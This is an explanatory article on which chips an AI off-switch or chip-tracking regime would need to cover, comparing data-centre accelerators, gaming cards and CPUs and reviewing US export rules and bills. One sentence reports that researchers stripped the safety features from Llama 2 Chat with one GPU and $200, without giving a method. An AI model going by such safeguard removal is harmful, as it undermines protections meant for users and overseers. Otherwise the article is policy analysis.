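# Which hardware an AI off-switch or chip-tracking regime would need to cover: data-centre accelerators, consumer graphics cards and CPUs

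## What is an AI off-switch, and why does it need a list of hardware?

An AI off-switch is the technical and legal capacity to stop dangerous AI training or use by restricting or shutting down the chips that do the computing. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe one in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Their off-switch is infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government or the UN Security Council, halt dangerous AI work worldwide and keep it halted for years or decades. They call this stoppage a Halt. Building the switch would not commit anyone to using it. They expect it to have several settings, since human misuse might call for a different response than a rogue AI system would.

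Chip engineers also use "off-switch" in a narrower sense. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through a chip, where they could block its use. Such circuits only help with future chips, and new designs take years to replace old ones. In the broader sense, an off-switch can be as simple as having whoever holds a chip unplug it or disconnect it from the network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates hardware-level controls as feasible in principle but uneven in maturity.

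An authority can hardly switch off a chip it does not know about, so off-switch proposals usually come with chip tracking, which records where specified chips are and who holds them, from manufacture to destruction. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. They also point out that an agreement limiting computing power has to specify which types of chip to track. Which types belong on that list depends on what the chips do.

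### Training, inference and the chips that do them

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting those numbers. After the main training run (pre-training), they refine the model through post-training, which usually needs much less computing. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

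The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a training run achieves about 30 per cent of the peak. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the total above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s would need about 39 days. A rule can therefore limit the size of the job, in FLOP, or the speed of the machine, in FLOP/s.

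Producing one answer from a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips, yet most AI computing went to inference (running trained models) because so many people were using the models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting a model use more computing power during inference to work through intermediate steps before it answers. So regulators can now learn somewhat less about a model's abilities from how much training it had.

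Three kinds of chip matter for the list.

A data-centre accelerator, such as the H100 or Google's TPU, is a chip built for large-scale AI computation in servers. It typically has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory, and fast links to nearby chips so that thousands of them can work on one task.

A consumer card is a graphics card sold to individuals, mainly for gaming, and is closely related to the accelerator. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally made to draw images, and the present era of AI began around 2010–2012, when researchers started training models on them.

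A CPU is the general-purpose processor found in every computer and server. In an AI server it mostly coordinates, with one CPU handing calculations to four or more accelerators, according to *A Growing Yard* (2024), an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chip designers have since been giving CPUs matrix extensions, which are circuits and instructions that speed up the matrix arithmetic AI models use. Running this arithmetic on the CPU avoids the delay of moving data between chips and makes the code easier to write.

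### Why govern chips rather than code or data?

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing hardware and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating the hardware because of four properties. Large AI installations are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and the buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also extremely concentrated. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

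Code and data are much harder to control than hardware. Once a paper or a set of weights is online, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

I̶t is easy to carry this argument further than it goes.

All four properties hold for accelerators in large data centres but less well for other hardware. A gaming card in a home has no cooling plant and no visible power draw. Its supply is still somewhat concentrated, because the same few factories make most high-end chips of every kind. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry of every high-end chip made that year would therefore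 have had over a hundred times as many entries as a registry of data-centre AI chips. Barnett and Scher, who want to use chips to control AI, warn that this may become less effective even for accelerators, as better algorithms reduce the computing that dangerous AI needs and more countries learn to make their own chips.

### Three aims that need different lists

People who call for an off-switch may want to prevent new large training runs, shut down existing models, or know where the chips are. These aims overlap, but a hardware list drawn up for one can fail badly at another.

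Preventing large training runs requires a list of very large computing clusters. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak rate. Gaming cards would not need to be listed unless somebody found a way to link enormous numbers of them.

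For models that already exist, the hardware the list needs to cover depends on who holds the weights. If a company keeps them private and serves millions of users from its own data centres, shutting down the accelerators there would stop the service. Open-weight models, whose parameters are public, can also run on other people's hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5, a family of models released in February 2026 with official deployment instructions and quantised versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Somebody who has downloaded a small model of this sort can run it at home, and that copy would keep working even if every data centre in the world closed. A list meant to stop existing models would have to include home hardware, or the authority would have to accept that it could not reach such copies.

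Existing law gives little guidance here. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the rules that use computing thresholds and finds that all of them attach obligations to training, not inference. It also cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who point out that a developer can stay below a training threshold and still reach frontier capabilities by spending more on inference.

Modifying an existing model falls somewhere between the two aims. In 2023 researchers removed the safety features of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Barnett and Scher argue that if fine-tuning (further small-scale training) is enough to make a model dangerous, an off-switch would require monitoring even very small amounts of computing.

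Chip tracking needs a list of individual products. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Someone could exceed that threshold by buying one H100 from each of seventeen sellers, and no single purchase would come near it. A registry therefore has to record individual chips by model, including those sitting idle in a warehouse. It may also cover chips that nobody intends to disable, though a longer registry has drawbacks. Before anyone builds one, Sastry and colleagues want to know whether it could exempt small consumers and how an oppressive government might misuse it.

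### Two ways for a list to be wrong

A list can leave out hardware that is able to do the dangerous thing, and it can sweep in hardware that is not.

Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude consumer-scale computing and non-AI chips, partly to protect privacy and partly because frontier training costs far more than any ordinary consumer could pay. They concede that this carries a risk, because nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, and the loss of performance might not deter a determined actor. But in February 2024 they judged training on massively decentralised hardware to be technically infeasible. That judgement could change as technology does, which is presumably why they also want regulators to review lists of covered hardware at least annually.

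Rules can also cover too much hardware, and US export controls may already have done so. In 2022 and 2023 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China. The types of chip it said it was targeting did not include CPUs, but the legal test was based on performance, and CPUs were getting faster at AI work. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to fall under the rules, probably unintentionally. Its analysts expected American designers to respond by disabling the matrix extensions in versions for the Chinese market. They also expected Chinese customers to switch to domestic suppliers because they feared losing access to American ones.

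Whether it was a mistake to cover the Xeons depends on the aim. As far as CSET's analysts knew, companies were using CPUs mainly to run existing models, not to train new ones, so the Xeons were mostly irrelevant to a rule against training. But there is a fair case for covering them, because the Commerce Department had said it was worried about China's deployment of AI as well as its development, and running models on CPUs also frees accelerators for training.

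Someone who thinks that a single secret project could end in human extinction will find leaving necessary hardware off the list far worse than including hardware unnecessarily. Even so, Barnett and Scher, who hold something like that view, want to monitor the minimum amount of computing necessary to avoid the risk. They expect monitoring to be more politically feasible if it is minimally invasive, and no chips would be covered if governments refused to adopt the regime.

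### An open question in the research

In their agenda of roughly 400 research questions, Barnett and Scher ask how likely gaming GPUs, data-centre CPUs and consumer CPUs are to matter to a Halt. They also ask what share of the world's computing power each makes up, how great the risk is that someone could repurpose them for dangerous AI development, and what an off-switch would look like if consumer hardware were enough for that. They do not answer these questions.

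Fourteen months later, in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten excluded consumer GPUs and CPUs from their analysis and left it to further research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. The exclusion is a reasonable way to keep the paper manageable, but some of their conclusions depend on it. They argue that monitoring chips inside a control regime stays workable even as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. One of their conditions is the restriction to accelerators, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features. In their section on future work, they say that hardware progress and low-bandwidth training, which can tolerate slow links between machines, will let a given quantity of computing run on consumer GPUs.

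## How far behind data-centre accelerators are consumer cards and CPUs?

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has about two-fifths of the peak speed of an H100 data-centre accelerator, and so, roughly, do the fastest server CPUs now. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 3 per cent of the H100's peak speed. The gaps in memory speed and in the speed of links between chips are often wider, and for some jobs they matter more.

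### Measuring speed with TPP

US export controls and some proposed agreements measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, a draft published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same TPP for both.

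An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations. Multiplying 989 by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of 15,824, which is one H100-equivalent. (The treaty's drafters round the speed up to 990 trillion and get 15,840.) Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses a slightly different method in its *AI Chip Sales* database. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which makes Google's TPUv7 worth about 2.3 H100s. Epoch says the choice of method rarely matters much.

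The advertised speeds of gaming cards can't be compared directly with the H100's. Under the treaty's formula, Nvidia's RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100-equivalents, although its advertised 3,352 trillion AI operations per second makes it look like more than three H100s. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if the developer has set the right parameters to zero. The treaty's formula excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to 1,676 trillion. Multiplying that by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704. For the older RTX 4090, Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, again with sparsity. Halving that and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284, or 0.33 H100-equivalents.

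Even these figures overstate the gaming cards' training speed. They assume that the chip keeps its running totals in 16 bits, but developers usually use 32 bits during training to stop rounding errors from building up. An H100 can do this at full speed, while the two gaming cards drop to half speed, which leaves the RTX 4090 with about a sixth of an H100's speed and the RTX 5090 with about a fifth.

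CPU makers rarely publish a comparable figure. In its 2024 analysis of export controls, CSET calculated one by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a top server CPU, has 128 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers using its matrix extensions. At 3.2 billion cycles per second, that comes to about 839 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 6,711, almost exactly the same as an RTX 5090.

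The comparison doesn't show that the two are interchangeable, because this method gives what CSET's analysts call a theoretical maximum. It assumes that the chip is properly cooled, that all the data is already in the registers (the tiny stores inside each core), and that no operation has to wait for the result of another. The result also depends on which clock speed is used. The 3.2 billion figure is the boost speed with all cores running, which CSET's analysts used where they could find it. At the Xeon's guaranteed base speed of 2 billion cycles a second, its TPP drops to about 4,200. The analysts complained that the US Commerce Department had not told companies which clock speed to use, which could decide whether a CPU needs an export licence.

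### What TPP leaves out

The table below compares eight kinds of hardware. All figures except the H100's TPP are approximate nominal values. The TPPs of the Mac and the laptop are rough estimates based on their graphics processors alone. Interconnect speeds are totals for both directions.

| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
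| Nvidia B200 (data-centre accelerator) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 180 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |
| Nvidia H100 (data-centre accelerator) | 15,824 | 1 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (workstation card) | 8,000 | 0.5 | 96 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 600 W |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 575 W |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,284 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 1,010 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 450 W |
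| Intel Xeon 6980P (server CPU) | up to 6,711 | up to 0.42 | up to 3,000 GB | 614–845 GB/s | 128 GB/s per slot | 500 W |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (desktop) | 900 | 0.06 | up to 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 20 GB/s | 480 W (whole machine) |
| Thin laptop, Intel Core Ultra 7 258V | 500 | 0.03 | 32 GB | 137 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 37 W (chip) |

Memory size limits which models a machine can run well. If the parameters don't fit, the chip spends most of its time waiting for them to load from slower memory or storage. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on one H100 but is slightly too big for an RTX 5090. It fits easily on a well-equipped Mac Studio, which has less than a seventh of the RTX 5090's TPP. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chip also has to store the adjustments to each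 parameter.

Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that memory. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter that the model uses. For a model that uses all 20 GB of its parameters for each token and serves one person, dividing the bandwidth by 20 GB gives a ceiling of about 168 tokens per second on an H100, 90 on an RTX 5090, 41 on the Mac and 7 on the laptop. The Xeon's ceiling is between 31 and 42, depending on which memory is installed. The Xeon has the same TPP as the RTX 5090 but at most about half its speed at this task, and it is at best about as fast as the Mac, which has far less TPP.

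Companies serving millions of users get around the bandwidth limit by batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to work on many people's answers at the same time. Arithmetic speed then matters more, so TPP is a reasonable first guide to how many customers a data centre can serve. It is a poor guide to whether someone can run a single copy of a model at home.

Interconnect speed matters when a job is too big for one chip. During training, chips have to share their results repeatedly, and they sit idle if the links are slow. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 GB/s through NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary connection. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have no NVLink and have to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which is 14 times slower for the 4090 and 7 times slower for the 5090. A link between two homes with gigabit broadband is about 3,600 times slower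 than NVLink. Interconnect speed is by far the largest gap between data-centre and home hardware, and TPP does not measure it.

Power use affects both running costs and how easily an authority could notice the machines. Matching one H100's TPP takes 2.4 RTX 5090s, which together draw nearly twice as much electricity.

Gaming cards are cheaper, though, for the same processing performance. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's release price as $34,000. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, or about $4,700 per H100-equivalent. Buyers have often had to pay much more than the launch price, but even at double that price the RTX 5090 would provide over three times as much TPP per dollar as the H100. This is one reason to take seriously the concern in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that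 some consumer cards could substitute for data-centre GPUs. The saving applies only to jobs that can run with smaller memory and slower links.

Peak speed can mislead even in comparisons between accelerators. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

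Operators can also get more work out of their hardware by arranging the chips differently, without changing any chip's peak speed or bandwidth. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025, which assigns the memory-heavy part of inference to some GPUs and the arithmetic-heavy part to others.

These discrepancies may well grow. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the arithmetic speed of AI hardware has doubled about every 2.3 years, but its memory bandwidth only about every 4.1 years. If that continues, memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, will limit more and more jobs.

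### Are AI chips really thousands of times faster?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, by which it means consumer CPUs. It makes the comparison to reassure readers that monitoring AI chips would have few side effects. The book suggests that international monitoring might start at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Another part of the supplement, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, sets the limit at eight unmonitored H100s, and nine would cost at least $270,000.

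In an online discussion, a critic objected that this was the wrong comparison. Consumer GPUs are the first home hardware that such a limit would affect, and the critic doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than one.

Someone who had helped write the passage agreed that GPUs might be the better comparison, but defended comparing AI chips with other computers as well. The drafter was mainly concerned about the treaty's cost to the public, and thought that banning the very best gaming cards would be tolerable but banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The drafter conceded that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer GPU was nowhere near a thousandfold and probably not even tenfold. Some of the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI were often within a factor of three of an H100, and the drafter expected the treaty to control those. The drafter guessed that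 an H100 was 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops, and added that there was no good published work to cite.

These guesses fit the manufacturers' figures well. The RTX 5090 is 2.4 times slower than an H100 by TPP, or about 5 times slower with 32-bit running totals, and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card is about 2 times slower by TPP. The laptop range is wide because it covers very different machines. A gaming laptop with the mobile version of the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 3,650, roughly a quarter of an H100's. An office laptop from around 2021 with only basic built-in graphics might have a TPP of 65, about 1/240 of an H100's.

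Another participant thought that the H100 and the RTX 5080, a cheaper gaming card, were about equally fast at roughly 50 trillion operations per second, and that the real difference was memory, with 80 GB on the H100 and 16 GB on the RTX 5080. They then partly took this back because they had overlooked the H100's advantages in low-precision arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The speed comparison is about right for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers mostly use lower-precision numbers, and the H100 is more than four times as fast by TPP.

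The "tens to thousands" figure probably comes from CSET's *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report with very similar wording. The drafter explained that the passage mentioned CPUs because its source did. *AI Chips* estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs for both training and running models.

This is still reasonable as a statement about consumer CPUs. A fast 16-core desktop CPU without matrix extensions has a TPP of about 160, a hundredth of an H100's. But CSET was comparing AI chips with CPUs, not data-centre hardware with home hardware. It counted every GPU as an AI chip, including one built into a larger chip, either because it was specialised for AI calculations or simply because it was a GPU. A gaming card therefore belongs with the AI chips in this comparison, and arguably so does the graphics processor in a laptop. Another participant in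 the discussion pointed out that most of a laptop's computing power is in its GPU. The CPU figure therefore doesn't serve the drafter's purpose either, because it cannot show how much a treaty would affect laptops.

The report's age also matters. It said that CPUs were becoming less and less useful for AI, but four years later other CSET researchers were asking whether CPUs with matrix extensions had become fast enough to need export licences.

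MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement has since given a much smaller number, putting an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of "most consumer PC hardware" without explaining how it reached that estimate. That range fits good gaming cards, from about the RTX 5070 upwards, but most PCs have no separate graphics card. On the figures in the table, even a fairly recent thin laptop is about 30 times slower than an H100. MIRI's range therefore understates the gap for a typical home PC by about as much as the earlier number overstated it for a gaming PC. Testing laptops, gaming cards and accelerators on the same AI tasks would give a better estimate than either.

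For a rule based on TPP, the critic's point about gaming cards matters more. Nineteen RTX 5090s have slightly more TPP than eight H100s. At the launch price, the nineteen cards would cost about $38,000, which a small business or a wealthy hobbyist could easily afford.

### How much computing power is in private hands?

Fairly good estimates exist for data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. Epoch builds its totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, and most of its estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts only dedicated accelerators from the largest designers, so its total excludes gaming cards, CPUs and laptops.

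No comparably careful estimate exists for consumer hardware. One informal calculation, posted online some years ago, assumed that Nvidia and AMD had shipped 12 million graphics cards a year for five years and that each could perform 20 trillion operations per second. That equals about 1.2 million H100s. But the calculation included data-centre cards. It also took the RTX 2080 as a typical card and ignored its dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic, which make it about four times as fast.

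A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose that people buy 20 to 60 million discrete gaming GPUs each year, either as cards or inside computers, and that each stays in use for five years. That would put 100 to 300 million GPUs in use. Suppose also that the average one has the computing power of 0.03 to 0.1 H100s. The RTX 3060, a popular mid-range card from 2021, has about 0.05. The total would then be 3 to 30 million H100-equivalents.

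So at the end of 2025, the combined peak speed of the world's gaming GPUs may have been anywhere from a fifth to twice that of its AI accelerators. The range is too wide to tell which group was ahead, but even the low estimate is too large to ignore. The balance is shifting towards data centres, however. If their capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, in line with Epoch's figure, it would reach around 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Gaming GPUs would then amount to between 7 and 75 per cent of that, if their own total stayed about the same.

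A billion computers without a separate graphics card, at 0.004 to 0.01 H100-equivalents each, would add 4 to 10 million H100-equivalents to the private total. Phones would also add to it, though their small memories make them even less useful for large models.

The best gaming cards probably account for only a small part of the computing power that people have at home. Assuming there are 2 to 5 million cards of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 class, together they provide 0.7 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. A registry limited to those cards would be far shorter than one covering every gaming GPU, but it would miss most of the computing power in homes.

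Nobody can use this private total the way a company uses a data centre. Matching 1,000 H100s would take about 2,400 RTX 5090s or 20,000 cards like the RTX 3060, and the owners would have to agree to their use, sell them or lose control of them to malware. The cards would still have the small memories and slow connections described above. For training, the private total is at best a distant upper limit on what someone could assemble. Each owner can run existing models separately, however, so the capacity for that use depends on how many of these machines have enough memory for a useful model.

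## Which chips do current export laws and tracking bills cover?

The US export rule for AI chips covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 as well as data-centre accelerators, because both cards exceed a speed limit that applies to gaming and data-centre chips alike. The rule does not cover slower gaming cards, including versions that Nvidia made for China and kept just under the limit. Two bills that Congress was preparing to pass in December 2026 would leave out all gaming cards. The rule and both bills concern exports, and none of them would let the US government locate the chips in American data centres or switch them off.

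### Speed and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a list of goods that may need an export licence. AI chips are listed under code 3A090. A second code, 4A090, covers circuit boards, servers and other computers that contain those chips, including a gaming PC with a covered graphics chip. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

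Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends on the chip's TPP and its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips counts towards the area. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

The limits date from October 2023. A chip needs to meet only one row of this table.

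| Part of the rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS's first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as its A100 accelerator but links of only 400 GB/s. A year later BIS dropped the interconnect test, which brought the RTX 4090 under the rule. That card had been exempt because it has no NVLink. BIS also added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one fast chip with several small ones, each under the speed limit.

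An exporter needs a licence to send listed chips to China, Russia and a number of other countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Sending an H100 to a German company in Germany does not require one.

### The data-centre marketing test

The density test alone would cover much of Nvidia's gaming range, because gaming chips pack their arithmetic circuits almost as tightly as accelerators do. But a note to 3A090 exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

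Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same silicon design. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so 3A090.a covers it. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, but the note exempts it because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

The exemption is reasonable because, without it, exporters would need licences for ordinary graphics cards, which sell in large numbers and mostly will never do AI work that concerns a government. But the seller decides how to market a chip, and marketing does not change what the chip can do. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, which supports the claim that these cards are not data-centre products. However, buyers abroad can ignore those terms, and Chinese workshops have reportedly rebuilt gaming cards to fit into servers.

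The marketing test is also hard for chip factories to apply, since they may not know who will eventually buy the chips they make for other companies. From January 2025, BIS required factories to presume that certain advanced chips were covered data-centre products. A factory could overcome the presumption in several ways, for example if BIS had approved the chip's designer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule in November 2026 narrowed those options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Chips from many Chinese designers are therefore now treated as data-centre products unless somebody shows otherwise.

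### Nvidia's top gaming cards under the rule

The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,284, which is above the 4,800 limit, so 3A090.a covers it regardless of its density or marketing. In 2023, however, BIS created a lighter procedure for chips above the limit that are marketed for gaming. The exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS decides whether to require a full licence. Nvidia stopped selling the card in China anyway and designed a replacement.

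That replacement was the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia announced at the end of 2023. It has 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384, which lowers its TPP to about 4,707, just under the first limit of 4,800. With a density of about 7.7, it would meet the second test, which requires only a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, but the note exempts gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. Chinese buyers could therefore get a card with about 11 per cent less AI speed than the RTX 4090 and the same amount of memory.

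The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, and 3A090.a covers it for the same reason as the RTX 4090. Its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, came out in January 2025 with its AI speed cut by 29 per cent, to a TPP of 4,750. Its density, about 6.3, would again have been high enough to cover a data-centre product. Nvidia kept the original 32 GB of memory and the memory bandwidth, so the RTX 5090 D should be about as fast as the full card at running a language model for one person. The cut matters more for training or for serving many users at once.

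Nvidia replaced this card too, with the RTX 5090 D V2 in August 2025. The new card has less memory, at 24 GB, and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, down from about 1,790. Neither figure counts toward TPP, so Nvidia probably reduced them because the US government had begun to restrict chips with fast memory.

### Why the AI Overwatch Act adds a memory test

The H20, a data-centre accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, exposed the weakness of the TPP test. It has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, and narrowly escapes the rule, which would have covered it if its TPP had been 2,400 or its density 3.2. Yet its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, more than an H100's, which makes it very good at running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government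 did not change the text of 3A090.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would put a test of this sort into law. The Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the bill in April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require a licence to send covered chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies from those countries, and the Secretary of State could designate more countries. Its speed and density limits are those of 3A090, with the two parts of the rule merged. It would also cover any chip with:

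- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more,
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together.

The RTX 5090 D V2 is just under the first of these limits, and the original RTX 5090 D is well over it.

The U.S. Senate bill excludes every chip that is not designed or marketed for use in a data centre, including gaming cards. The exclusion applies however fast the chip is, whereas the one in 3A090 ends above a certain speed. The table compares the two definitions.

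| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Covered by 3A090? | Covered by the AI Overwatch Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | data centres | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s | yes | yes |
| H20 | data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s | no | yes, by memory |
| L4 | data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 GB/s | yes | yes |
| RTX 4070 Ti | gaming | 2,560 | 8.7 | 504 GB/s | no | no |
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,284 | 8.7 | 1,010 GB/s | yes | no |
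| RTX 4090 D | gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,010 GB/s | no | no |
| RTX 5090 | gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,790 GB/s | yes | no |
| RTX 5090 D | gaming | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,790 GB/s | no | no |

The bill would add a section to existing export law, so BIS's limit of 4,800 would presumably still apply to gaming cards. But BIS set that limit itself and could raise it as gaming cards get faster. The bill itself would exempt a future gaming card as fast as an H100.

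Workstation cards are harder to classify than gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has half the TPP of an H100 and more memory. Nvidia sells the same chip in a server edition for data centres and a workstation edition for desktop computers. The server edition is clearly covered, but the workstation edition may well be exempt, depending on how BIS or a court reads "designed or marketed", even though it is much better for AI than any gaming card.

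The bill also sets a higher tier of "restricted" chips, which starts at a TPP of 21,000. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is in this tier, but the H100 is not. For chips that first go on sale after 1 January 2026, the tier starts at the ordinary limit of 4,800. Gaming cards and CPUs are exempt from this tier too.

The Commerce Department could start changing the technical limits in these definitions only two years after submitting an AI strategy that the bill requires, and each change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee. By comparison, Nvidia took about two months to respond to the October 2023 rule with the RTX 4090 D, a graphics card designed to comply with it.

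### How the Chip Security Act came to exclude gaming cards

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It is the closest thing to a chip-tracking law that Congress has considered, because it deals with where chips go after they are sold, while the AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with who may buy them.

That first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, would have required location verification on every covered chip exported to any foreign country. It defined covered chips by their export codes: 3A090, 4A090, two related codes and anything "substantially similar". It had no exemption of its own for gaming cards, so only the exemptions BIS had written would have applied. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would therefore probably have needed location checks, even when shipped to allies such as Germany, while the RTX 4090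 D would not.

Huizenga's later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), removed that possibility by excluding products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, whatever their speed. He offered it in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It also excludes CPUs, which the existing rule can cover by accident, and chips that mainly direct network traffic. It requires the Commerce Department to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

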